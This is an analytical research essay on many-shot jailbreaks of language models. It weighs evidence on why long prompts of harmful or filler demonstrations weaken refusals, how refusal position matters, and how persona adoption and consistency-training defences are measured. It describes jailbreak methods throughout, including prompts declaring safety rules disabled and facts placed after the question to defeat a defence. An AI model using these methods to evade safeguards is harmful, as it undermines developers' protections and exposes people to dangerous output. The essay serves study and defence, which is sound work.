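A prompt with 256 demonstrations is also very long, repeats one format hundreds of times, and puts tens of thousands of tokens between the developer's instructions and the final question. Any of these could weaken a model's refusals without giving it evidence about which character is speaking, and a curve plotted against the number of demonstrations would include their effects.

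### Filler and repeated examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* makes the widest comparison. It filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text, then asked Llama and Qwen models 50 harmful questions that models had refused when asked without that text. GPT-4o judged the replies.

They first varied the density of the demonstrations, filling the prompt with 128 long harmful answers, 512 medium ones or about 2,000 short ones (one table gives 1,024). Success depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of demonstrations. Topic also made little difference. A mixture of topics did no better than a single one, whereas Anil and colleagues found that a mixture did better with Claude 2.0.

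The researchers then tested prompts without harmful content. On the Llama models, ordinary questions with helpful answers worked at least as well as harmful demonstrations. Paul Graham's essays, which contain no questions or answers, worked better than harmful demonstrations on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model. Meaningless Latin-style text also worked on the Llama models, as did one harmless question-and-answer pair copied hundreds of times. The copied answer is harmless, so it can't be making the models more willing to help with a crime by pointing to a criminal adviser.

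But nearly all of these prompts opened with an instruction telling the model that its safety rules were disabled and that it was a secret AI that shares any information. This describes a character, and descriptions can work better than demonstrations. With an ordinary opening instruction, the models mostly resisted even the harmful demonstrations, except near the maximum length. The filler results therefore show how well a jailbreak instruction works in a long prompt, but little about the effect of filler by itself. Harmful demonstrations may even have made the attack less effective by making it easier to recognise, which would explain why harmless text worked better.

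Prompt length alone doesn't explain the results very well either. Success first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens with question-and-answer pairs, but at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens with essays. If only length mattered, both would have peaked at the same length.

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful demonstrations raised the attack success rate and harmless ones didn't, which is closer to what a character account would predict. The pattern reversed in the instruction-tuned version, so post-training may have created much of the vulnerability to filler.

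Two other experiments serve as rough controls for prompt length, since both used a series of question-and-answer pairs. Demonstrations that were only about discrimination didn't get Claude 2.0 to answer deceptive requests, and biographical facts about harmless characters produced almost no misalignment.

#### Repetition and the power law

Repetition could affect the negative log-likelihood (NLL) even when it doesn't affect the success rate. Anil and colleagues note that their simplified attention model also covers the simplest kind of copying, in which a network continues a string such as "a a a a". The network does this with an induction head, a component that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. A power law could therefore appear even in a prompt that contains no character for the model to play.

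Their HarmBench experiment has a related weakness. The benchmark has too few requests in each category to fill a long prompt, so single-category prompts repeated some requests. Part of the advantage of matching demonstrations may have come from that repetition.

In one test in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily with more demonstrations, but the success rate stayed close to zero at most numbers of demonstrations. The researchers concluded that the NLL is unreliable for long prompts because it tends to fall with length anyway. That seems too strong, since an answer's NLL can fall while the answer is still too unlikely to appear often. But they are right that some of the fall may come from length alone. Measuring the NLL of the same answers after filler instead of demonstrations would show how much.

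### Length without a jailbreak

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful and harmless tasks that required several software tools. Before or after the task, they put up to 200,000 tokens of padding that contained no demonstrations or jailbreak instruction.

Lengthening a prompt can change how often a model refuses harmful tasks, but the direction of the change depends on the model. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, or to about half its starting value according to the main text. GPT-5 refused most of the harmful tasks at every length.

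The agents also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. A model that can no longer follow a task may fail to help with a crime without having become safer, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals had causes other than safety training.

Padding before the task did less damage than padding after it. Many-shot prompts put the demonstrations before the question, so the result for padding before the task is more relevant to them. Random tokens are also extreme filler, and GPT-4.1-nano handled coherent text better.

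### Curves that rise and then fall

Several success curves reverse direction as the number of examples grows, which a power law can't do. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) tested ordinary many-shot prompts on several open models. They used HarmBench and AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and counted a question as a success if any of three attempts worked.

| Demonstrations | Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | GLM-4 9B, AdvBench |
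|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 26.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 26.5% | 3.1% | 34.2% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 29.8% | 7.1% | 34.0% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 38.3% | 8.9% | 32.1% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 43.0% | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 40.3% | 11.0% | 32.9% |

Llama's rate peaked at 64 demonstrations on both benchmarks. Each later drop is about one standard error, so the table alone is equally consistent with a plateau. But the rate for a strengthened version of the attack fell from 74% to 58% on AdvBench over the same range, a drop far too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues also found a peak at 64 for this model. Nearly all of GLM-4's gain came within the first eight demonstrations, and its rate then stayed flat.

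Ma and colleagues suggest two causes. Models with about 8 billion parameters can accept long prompts but may use them poorly. Or developers may have trained the newer models against many-shot attacks of a particular length, which would lower the curve at that length and leave it higher at others. Llama 3.1 received safety training aimed at long prompts. Testing the models on a harmless learning task would help separate these explanations, because poor use of long prompts should make performance on that task level off or decline too, while safety training should not affect it.

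The measured effect of adding examples can also depend on how successes are counted. Ma and colleagues scored the same replies with a judge model and with a list of refusal phrases. For Qwen on AdvBench, going from 32 to 128 demonstrations raised the success rate from 8.9% to 11.0% according to the judge, but lowered it from 46% to 35% according to the phrase list. Many of the replies contained no refusal phrase but were harmless and only loosely related to the question.

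The attack may change most in the last tenth of the context window. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports that success often rebounded near the maximum length. Arora and colleagues left the last tenth out of their fits because many models degrade there, so their fitted curves don't predict this rebound.

### Where one refusal goes

If demonstrations were interchangeable pieces of evidence, their order wouldn't matter. In a small test, Ma and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations in 30 successful many-shot prompts, and most still worked on Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B. Prompts that had failed before shuffling still failed afterward. These results seem to support interchangeability, but every demonstration showed the same kind of compliance, so shuffling them changed very little. The outcome may have depended mostly on the final question.

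Adding one demonstration of the opposite kind is a better test. Chen and colleagues inserted one harmful request with a refusal into many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and varied its position. The table also gives their success rates as log-odds.

| Position of the refusal | Success, HarmBench | Fall in log-odds | Success, AdvBench | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
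| Start | 58.0% | 0.23 | 69.0% | 0.29 |
| Middle | 42.5% | 0.86 | 51.2% | 1.04 |
| After the final question | 4.2% | 3.68 | 4.5% | 4.14 |

The Bayesian account can explain the size of the last effect, but not why it depends on position. A character who complies with everything would almost never refuse, so one refusal could outweigh dozens of harmful answers. But it should then outweigh them wherever it appears, and the same refusal had about fifteen times as much effect at the end as at the start. Ten refusals placed elsewhere did little better than one. A defence that inserts ten refusals, normally at the start, only reduced the HarmBench rate to 55.0%.

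The model could still be inferring a character if it allows for the speaker to change partway through the prompt. A person who complied an hour ago and refused just now will probably refuse again. In the table, the refusal loses roughly three quarters of its remaining effect for each half of the prompt that separates it from the reply. If the prompt has 32 to 64 demonstrations (the paper is inconsistent about the number), each later demonstration reduces the refusal's remaining effect by 4% to 8%.

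If harmful demonstrations fade at the same rate, the attack should level off, because new demonstrations end up only replacing the ones that have faded. Fading could explain this plateau, but not a fall in the attack's success. At that rate, 32 demonstrations should have 80% to 94% of the effect of 64, and in Ma and colleagues' results for Llama on AdvBench, they have 89%. The agreement is encouraging but rough, since it rests on three positions and on log-odds computed from averages. The explanation also can't hold for Claude 2.0, where the attack's success rates kept rising up to 205 demonstrations.

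The last position also puts the refusal between the attacker's question and the reply. Even so, the model evidently still answered questions unless they were harmful, rather than treating them as already dealt with. With the refusal added after each question, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and it refused hardly any more harmless requests than before. The refusal seems to have acted more like a reminder of a rule than a small amount of evidence about a speaker.

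Chen and colleagues instead propose that demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning. They recorded the model's internal activations at the end of a harmful question as they increased the number of harmful demonstrations to 16. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. So the demonstrations may change how the model classifies the request, and not only who it infers is speaking. They didn't compare this with adding harmless filler, so the prompt's increasing length could have caused some of the movement.

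In these models, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a refusal added after the question can affect the reply but not the activations already computed for the question. The paper's explanation of the defence, that the added refusal pulls those activations back, therefore has a gap.

### Warnings and prepended refusals

On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues tried two defences that change only the prompt. An attack with 205 harmful demonstrations succeeded 61% of the time. Putting 20 refusals before the demonstrations reduced this to 54%, while a written warning reduced it to 2%.

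The comparison changes both the wording and the position of the added text, so it doesn't establish that instructions beat demonstrations. The refusals came only at the start, while the warning came at both ends. The first part of the warning told the model that a question might be meant to trick it. The second part, directly after the question, reminded the model to reply only if doing so didn't conflict with its principles.

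Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that position accounted for much of the effect. They put a safety reminder in the system prompt, at the start, and tested Llama 3.1 8B on 50 AdvBench questions. Adding the reminder changed the attack's success rate from 2% to 0% with eight demonstrations, from 48% to 42% with 64, and from 42% to 44% with 128. Two percentage points is one question, so the reminder had no measurable benefit at the longest length. The different model and wording could explain some of the contrast with Claude. The missing experiment would test one warning and one refusal at the same positions in the same prompts.

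Adding demonstrations also moves the developer's system prompt further from the reply, so its influence may fade as the early refusal's did. The success rate could then rise even if later demonstrations added no evidence. To test this, researchers could repeat the system prompt just before the final question and compare the results with a version that repeats a neutral passage of the same length there.

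### Control conditions

For yes-or-no questions about narcissism, an experimenter could compare these prompts, all of the same length in tokens:

| Text before the final question | Question-and-answer format | Evidence for the narcissist |
|---|---|---|
| 128 narcissistic answers | throughout | strong |
| The same questions with the answers shuffled | throughout | little or none |
| Ordinary prose | none | none |
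| Prose, then 16 narcissistic answers | at the end | moderate |
| 16 narcissistic answers, then prose | at the start | moderate |
| A harmless labelling task | throughout | none |

The prose condition measures the effect of length. It needs an ordinary opening instruction so that the prompt contains no jailbreak. Comparing 16 answers placed after the prose with the same 16 answers in a short prompt shows whether length changes their effect. Putting the prose after the answers instead shows whether their effect weakens when they are farther from the end of the prompt.

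*LongGuard* (2026) uses a similar design for guardrails, the separate classifiers that check text for harmful content. It places a test item at five positions in neutral text, from the beginning to the end. Neutral text lengthens the input but also dilutes the harmful part, so *LongGuard* also fills some inputs entirely with copies of the unsafe item. If a classifier fails on these inputs, it has a problem with length itself. Copies are a less neutral control for a model that generates text, because they also encourage the model to repeat them.

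Shuffling the answers keeps the words, format and length while breaking the link between each question and its answer. It works well on the balanced personality questions, where shuffled answers fit the character only about half the time. It works poorly for harmful requests, because a bomb recipe given in reply to a question about fraud still shows an assistant that is willing to give out the recipe.

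The harmless task, such as learning arbitrary labels for digits, should use the same number and length of examples as the character prompts. The experimenter should fit the harmless task's curve separately for each checkpoint, because post-training may have changed how the model learns from long prompts in general.

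## Whether the fitted curve measures a narrowed range of characters

Anyone who reads a fitted curve as a measure of how far post-training has narrowed a model is relying on five claims:

1. When answers that fit a character become more likely, the model is taking on that character.
2. The fit separates the model's initial reluctance from how easily examples change its answers.
3. When two checkpoints have different parameters, narrowing is the cause.
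4. The characters in the test represent the whole range.
5. One number can summarise the result.

Each claim faces a serious objection. Most of the objections have a workable reply, but it usually makes the experiment larger.

### Copying an answer pattern

In most of the experiments behind the fitted curves, the demonstrations and the test questions come from the same list. The yes-or-no questions in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* are balanced, so a model can't match the character by repeating one word, but it could still do so by reversing its usual answers. The default assistant rejects the narcissist's view on nearly every question, so reversing its answers would match the narcissist almost perfectly. The same rule would also work for the psychopath and the moral nihilist, so a model could match all three without using any information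 about what such people are like.

A good fit doesn't show that the curve measures a narrowed range of characters. Bigelow and colleagues' formula fits the financial-news task with scrambled labels almost as well as it fits the personality traits, even though that task has no character for the model to take on.

The best reply is that examples also change answers to questions unlike the ones in the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, by Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, found that narrow sets of examples led Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. A general habit of giving bad answers could explain that result, but not why the answers depend on whom the prompt describes.

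Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide the widest comparison of this kind in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model biographical facts about 44 figures, 24 of them harmful and 20 harmless. (The main text says Gemma 3 and the appendix Gemma 2.) They then asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and had it choose between a hundred strangers and absolute power. With 32 facts in the prompt, the model identified as the harmful figures 93% of the time and as the harmless ones 97% of the time. A judge scored its answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and they averaged 11 for the harmful figures and 90 for the harmless ones. Both groups had the same format and questions, so most of the gap must come from what the model knows about each person. The two groups' scores came close but didn't overlap. The highest-scoring harmful figure was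 Genghis Khan, at 58, and the lowest-scoring harmless one was Cleopatra, at 65.

This reply shows that models do more than copy, but a particular curve may still measure only copying if its test questions come from the same list as the demonstrations. A better test would use demonstrations about one trait, for example deserving special treatment, and questions about another, such as taking criticism. It would also include questions on which a narcissist and the assistant agree, since a model that only reverses its usual answers would get those wrong. Even if the model is knowingly playing a part, that part is within the range of characters it will play.

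### Reluctance and slow learning

If the fit could be trusted, each parameter would describe a different kind of narrowing.

| Change after post-training | What it could mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher intercept C, or lower prior log-odds b | The character is harder to reach | Greater confidence, more refusals, an unfamiliar template |
| Smaller exponent α, or smaller evidence strength γ | Each example persuades the model less | Slower learning from all examples, or a floor that the fit mistakes for a gentler slope |
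| Higher floor K | The character may be out of reach | Fixed wording in long answers, or refusals that no number of examples removes |

However, the parameters can compensate for one another. The table below gives the probability of the fitting answer, calculated from the belief-dynamics formula with two sets of parameter values.

| Demonstrations | b = −6, γ = 1, δ = 0.5 | b = −7, γ = 2, δ = 0.688 |
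|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 36 | 50% | 29% |
| 128 | 99.5% | 89% |

Hardly any experiment could distinguish the two curves between one and eight demonstrations. Yet compared with the other fit, one would describe a model that is just over a third as likely to start as the character but learns twice as much from the first example. The crossover points are also far apart, at 36 and about 55 demonstrations.

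The measurement at zero demonstrations would separate the curves, but the first demonstration also teaches the answer format. Measurements beyond the crossover are safer. Bigelow and colleagues used 25 different numbers of demonstrations from 0 to 128, which is enough for small models. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama began to match the characters after a few examples, so most of those measurements would fall on its upper plateau and help little in estimating γ or δ. For a model that learns this fast, the experimenter needs weaker evidence, such as questions on which a narcissist and an ordinary person often agree.

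The questions also affect the parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, narcissism had a later crossover than the other four traits and responded less to weak steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism questions carry a weaker signal of the trait. A researcher comparing narcissism with psychopathy might therefore mistake a difference between the questionnaires for a difference in how strongly post-training suppressed each trait. Comparing two checkpoints on the same questionnaire largely avoids this problem.

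More data doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. Arora and colleagues point out that, with the Bayesian scaling law, the curves directly measure only how likely each process makes its own text. How likely each process makes the others' text has to be inferred from the fit, and those estimates can easily fit noise. Some of the fits failed because parameters reached extreme values, so the researchers limited them. They also required each process to give its own text a higher probability than the other processes gave it, which made the fit slightly worse but the parameters easier to interpret.

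Rival formulas fit about equally well, so a drop in the prior should count as a finding only if it still appears when the formula is changed. The crossover point is more robust because a researcher can read it off the data without fitting a formula. But it doesn't separate a low prior from slow learning, which the parameters were supposed to do.

### Other causes of a difference between checkpoints

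Even a perfectly estimated change in b or γ might have a cause unrelated to characters. The template and the softmax temperature are the easiest other causes to check. An experimenter can test for the template by running the instruction-tuned model with and without it, and for the temperature by comparing the ratio b/γ, which stays the same if the model's predictions have only become more confident.

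Refusals need to be measured separately because they can raise an answer's negative log-likelihood (NLL) without changing how likely it is relative to other answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.8. Training then makes it open with a refusal 90% of the time and leaves the other answers in the same proportion. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.02 and its NLL rises from 1.6 to 3.9, yet "yes" is still a quarter as likely as "no". Recording the probability of both words, and of everything else, would show that both had lost probability to other openings.

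A model can resist a character without refusing to play it. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely refused outright when they asked who it was, and instead kept answering as the assistant. With a system prompt naming Voldemort, it scored 0.43 on identifying as him, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Whether to count refusals as narrowing depends on the purpose. A novelist who wants a villain's dialogue gets none whether the model refuses to play the villain or has lost the ability to, but a researcher studying what the model has kept from pretraining would want to separate the two.

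A less obvious problem is that b compares the character with everything else the model might produce, and post-training changes those alternatives. In an instruction-tuned model the alternative is mostly the assistant, whereas a base model might produce many other speakers, many of whom would also say that they deserve special treatment.

Suppose a narcissist says yes to such questions 90% of the time, the crowd 40% and the assistant 5%. In the simplest Bayesian model, each "yes" adds ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, to the narcissist's log-odds in the base model, and ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.9, in the instruction-tuned one. If post-training lowers the narcissist's prior probability from 1% to 0.01%, the crossover moves from 5.7 demonstrations to 3.2. It comes sooner despite the lower prior because a few answers are enough to rule out the assistant. A real crowd would include other boastful speakers, whom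 those answers wouldn't rule out, so the base model might need even more demonstrations.

Wolf and colleagues conjectured this effect when they suggested that post-training makes a bad character easier to recognise. γ can therefore be larger after post-training even if the model hasn't become more open to the character, and training may have had an effect even if the crossover is unchanged. Bigelow and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, and they list the restriction to two alternatives as a limitation. Testing several characters at each checkpoint helps, since they all compete with the same assistant or the same crowd.

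#### Choosing a control task

A researcher can use a harmless control task to check whether the model now learns differently from examples of every kind. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law on harmless tasks, so the researcher can fit the same formula to the control. The choice of task matters a great deal, because a control based on school mathematics would probably show no loss, given what Sorensen and colleagues found on tests of general ability. The researcher would then blame the whole change on narrowing.

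Scrambled labels are a better match, because the model has to give up an answer it would normally prefer. Bigelow and colleagues found that this task takes substantially more examples than the personality traits do. The control therefore needs longer prompts, with filler to separate the effect of length.

But a control can also be too similar to the task it is compared with. If post-training has made all of the model's defaults harder to change, that may make the model less likely both to call good news "negative" and to speak as a sea captain. Subtracting the first effect from the second would then remove part of the narrowing that the experiment is meant to measure. There is no neutral way to decide whether to make this adjustment, so a study should report the change both with and without it.

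### Two models with the same jailbreak curve

In a hypothetical example, two developers train instruction-tuned models from the same base model. In the base model, every character has b = −3, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, so each takes over after nine demonstrations. One developer trains a selective model by lowering b to −6 only for harmful characters. The other trains a rigid model by lowering b to −6 for every character except the assistant.

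A many-shot jailbreak gives exactly the same curve for the selective model and the rigid one, with the crossover at 36 demonstrations. A better fit can't distinguish the two models, because every demonstration in the test shows a harmful character. If the demonstrations show a sea captain instead, the selective model crosses over at 9 and the rigid one at 36.

Only the rigid model has a narrower range of characters in the ordinary sense. The selective model can no longer easily play characters from one part of the range, which is presumably what its developer wanted. A study of harmful characters alone can therefore measure how well training suppressed them, but it can't show that training narrowed the range in general.

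Gautam and colleagues produced a model much like the rigid one. They used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt with added material as it would respond without it. They recorded the model's answers to questions such as "What is your name?", placed 4 to 32 facts about Hitler before the same questions, and fine-tuned the model to give its original answers. The training used 200 of these examples and 200 ordinary instructions, and took about twelve minutes. Afterwards, the model adopted none of the 44 characters, from Stalin to Mozart, at any number of facts. Training on facts about Gandhi instead had the same effect.

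This looks like a general rule against becoming the person the facts describe, because the test included harmless figures. Testing only Hitler, or only the harmful figures, would have suggested a narrowly targeted defence.

The rule may not be general, because the nineteen training questions included all four test questions. The model had therefore practised the assistant's answers to those exact questions with a biography placed before them. Some of the characters might have returned if the model had been asked new questions.

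The researchers also trained versions by matching the model's internal activity, instead of its final answers, with and without the facts. The table gives the results with 32 facts in the prompt.

| What the training matched | Adoption, harmful | Adoption, harmless | Alignment, harmful | Alignment, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 93% | 97% | 11 | 90 |
| Final answers | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
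| Activations inside the feed-forward layers | 0% | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| Attention patterns | 49% | 52% | 49 | 98 |
| Activations passed between layers | 39% | 49% | 69 | 96 |

All four versions were trained on Hitler, and all four reduced adoption of harmless characters about as much as adoption of harmful ones. Matching attention patterns raised the average alignment score from 11 to 49 for harmful characters and from 90 to 98 for harmless ones, but harmless characters had little room to improve, so we can't tell from these scores alone whether the effect was selective.

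After the feed-forward training, every harmful character in the table scored exactly 100 on one measure and every harmless one exactly 60, although the model no longer adopted any of them. This is odd because if the model had ignored the facts completely, its answers should have scored the same in both groups. Either the facts still influenced the answers or the judge applied different standards.

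For activations passed between layers, Gautam and colleagues suggest that training suppressed characters with an obvious ideology and left those defined mainly by their biographies. Their results fit this poorly. After training, the model never adopted Pythagoras or Marie Antoinette, but it still adopted Mao half the time. Each of these rates comes from only six answers, so much of the pattern may be noise.

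Claude Haiku 4.5 may be a commercial example of a rigid model. Berczi and colleagues tested it with Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie, and they describe its adoption of all four characters as shallow. Harm avoidance doesn't fully explain this resistance, since it extends to Curie. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's character training actively suppresses other personas. This is plausible, but without the base model we can't tell how much of the resistance came from post-training.

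### Choosing the characters

Any panel will favour some kinds of character because it can't include them all. The 44 figures are nearly all famous people or well-known villains, and none is an ordinary accountant or a shy teenager. Famous figures are convenient because the model has learned a lot about them. Facts about an obscure figure may not identify anyone the model learned about in training, so if the villains were famous and the harmless characters obscure, a selective model could look rigid, or even biased towards villains.

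The harmless characters in a panel also shouldn't all resemble the assistant. Instruction tuning improved accuracy in only seven of the comparisons by Sorensen and colleagues, and two of those involved predicting what a person wants from a chatbot. A panel of teachers, librarians and consultants might similarly show no narrowing, because those characters already resemble what the training rewards. The 275 roles that Lu and colleagues used, from consultant to ghost, would make a good list to draw from at random. A random draw also gives an average with a margin of error, which isn't possible with a hand-picked set of villains.

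Harmless characters also need their own scoring. Five of the six components of the value-drift score in *Personascope* measure refusals and alignment, so Curie scores close to zero even when a model adopts her fully, as Berczi and colleagues acknowledge. Each character in a panel should have questions that it would answer differently from the assistant, such as questions about comfort for a monk or about taking risks for a sea captain.

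The objection that a panel is never complete applies to almost any measurement of a large population. An incomplete panel limits the claim to the kinds of character it includes, which is a much smaller problem than including only harmful ones.

### An invented comparison of two checkpoints

This example uses made-up numbers to show how a study might compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version on two harmful characters, two harmless ones and a control task with scrambled labels. To keep the arithmetic simple, δ is 0.5 throughout, which makes the crossover point (−b/γ)², and the base model has γ = 1 for every character and the control task.

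| | b, base | b, tuned | Change in b | γ, tuned | Crossover, base | Crossover, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissist | −3 | −6 | −3 | 1.2 | 9 | 25 |
| Swindler | −4 | −8 | −4 | 0.8 | 16 | 100 |
| Sea captain | −3 | −4 | −1 | 0.8 | 9 | 25 |
| Monk | −4 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 | 16 | 100 |
| Scrambled labels | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |

For the narcissist, the tuned model has −b/γ = 6/1.2 = 5, and squaring this gives 25 demonstrations. For the sea captain, the ratio is 4/0.8, which is also 5.

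After post-training, the crossover point rises from 9 to 25 demonstrations for both the narcissist and the sea captain, and from 16 to 100 for both the swindler and the monk. Taken alone, these counts would suggest that post-training treats harmful and harmless characters alike.

The prior log-odds, which apply before the prompt contains any examples, give a different result. Post-training divided the odds of the narcissist by 20 and those of the swindler by 55, but those of the sea captain and the monk by only 2.7. By this measure, the tuned model is much closer to the selective model than to the rigid one.

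Differences in evidence strength reconcile the two results. The narcissist's answers are stronger evidence in the tuned model than in the base model, perhaps because the assistant rarely gives such answers, and this partly offsets his lower prior. The monk's answers are only half as strong as they were in the base model, so the tuned model takes many examples to start playing him even though his prior hardly changed.

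On the control task, the prior didn't change, which is evidence against a general rise in confidence, since that would have moved b further from zero. But γ fell from 1 to 0.8, so the tuned model learns more slowly from examples in general. That slowdown alone multiplies every crossover by 1/0.8², or 1.56. Correcting for it lowers the tuned crossovers to 16 for the narcissist and the sea captain, and 64 for the swindler and the monk. All four characters are still harder to reach than in the base model, so slower learning explains only part of the increase.

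A real study would have to report margins of error for these values. The priors for the sea captain and the monk fell by only 1, the same as the difference between the priors of the two nearly identical curves earlier in this section. Because the measurements cover only one to eight demonstrations, these drops could be an artefact of the fit. The changes of 3 and 4 for the harmful characters would be harder to attribute to the fit. But each group has only two characters, so one unusual choice of character could change the averages considerably.

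The example also leaves out the template. Accounting for it would require a third set of curves, for the tuned model on plain text. A reasoning checkpoint would need many sampled answers for each point.

It would be better to report the whole table than an average. The crossover point is the right column for predicting how long a prompt has to be, while the change in b is more relevant to what training did to the model's starting preferences. The two measures differ here for good reason, and averaging them would hide that the monk and the swindler became hard to reach in different ways.

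### Counting the examples needed to reach a character

Berczi and colleagues propose a simpler safety test, which they call a mode-reachability evaluation. It only counts how many harmless examples are needed to bring out each harmful character. The test doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so it works on commercial and reasoning models, and its prompts contain nothing dangerous. The result is also easy to explain to someone unfamiliar with log-odds.

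The count is a crossover point, so a high count alone doesn't show whether the cause is a low prior, as with the swindler, or weak evidence, as with the monk. This may not matter much for a safety test. A developer who wants to know how much text turns the assistant into a villain can use the count without knowing why it is high.

Choosing the threshold is harder. With the 1984 Terminator, GPT-4.1 started at 44% evil responses after one example and levelled off below 80%. A 40% threshold would therefore give a count of one example, a 50% threshold would give a higher count, and the model would never reach an 80% threshold. When a model doesn't reach the threshold, its count should be recorded as greater than the largest number of examples tried. Leaving such cases out of an average would make resistant models look less resistant than they are.

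The scale may also be too coarse to rank models. Kim and colleagues report counts ranging only from 3 to 10 facts, and replacing one vague fact with a more distinctive one could easily move a count by two or three, a large part of that range. Comparing models would require testing each one on the same facts in several random orders. Even then, the count would describe an average selection of facts, while an attacker would look for the most effective selection.

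A more basic question is what the model must do to count as having reached the character. Berczi and colleagues later switched to two separate scores because the identity a model claims is a poor guide to its behaviour. One of their test cases was Spiral, a persona that a short seed prompt can bring out in GPT-4o. The model adopted it deeply, scoring 0.81, but still refused all 40 harmful requests. Another was Thor, a persona that had appeared in a model trained in a study of reward hacking and described itself as an AI that exposes threats to the AI community. The model called itself Thor in all eight samples but also refused all 40 requests.

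The same results offer some support for counting identity claims. The model's values did not drift far in any of the combinations of model, character and method unless it also adopted the identity. If that holds more widely, identity claims would appear before harmful behaviour or at the same time as examples are added to the prompt, and so would serve as an early warning. This would apply only to named characters, because in an ordinary many-shot jailbreak the model gives harmful answers without ever claiming to be anyone but the assistant.

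The proposed test would be much more informative if it paired each villain with a harmless figure of similar fame, using equally distinctive facts. If the model needed 30 facts to play Stalin and 5 to play Einstein, the developer would have evidence of selective training. If it needed 30 for both, the model might be rigid or slow to learn from examples, and the scrambled-label task would help to decide which.

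A developer could also train a model to pass the test. After the twelve minutes of consistency training used by Gautam and colleagues, a model would get a perfect result on all 24 harmful characters, since no number of facts they tried brought one out. But none of their methods stopped a version of the attack that puts the same facts after the question instead of before it. A reachability test would therefore need to vary the position and format of the facts and keep its questions out of the training data. Otherwise, a high count might mean only that the model had learned to recognise the test's usual layout.
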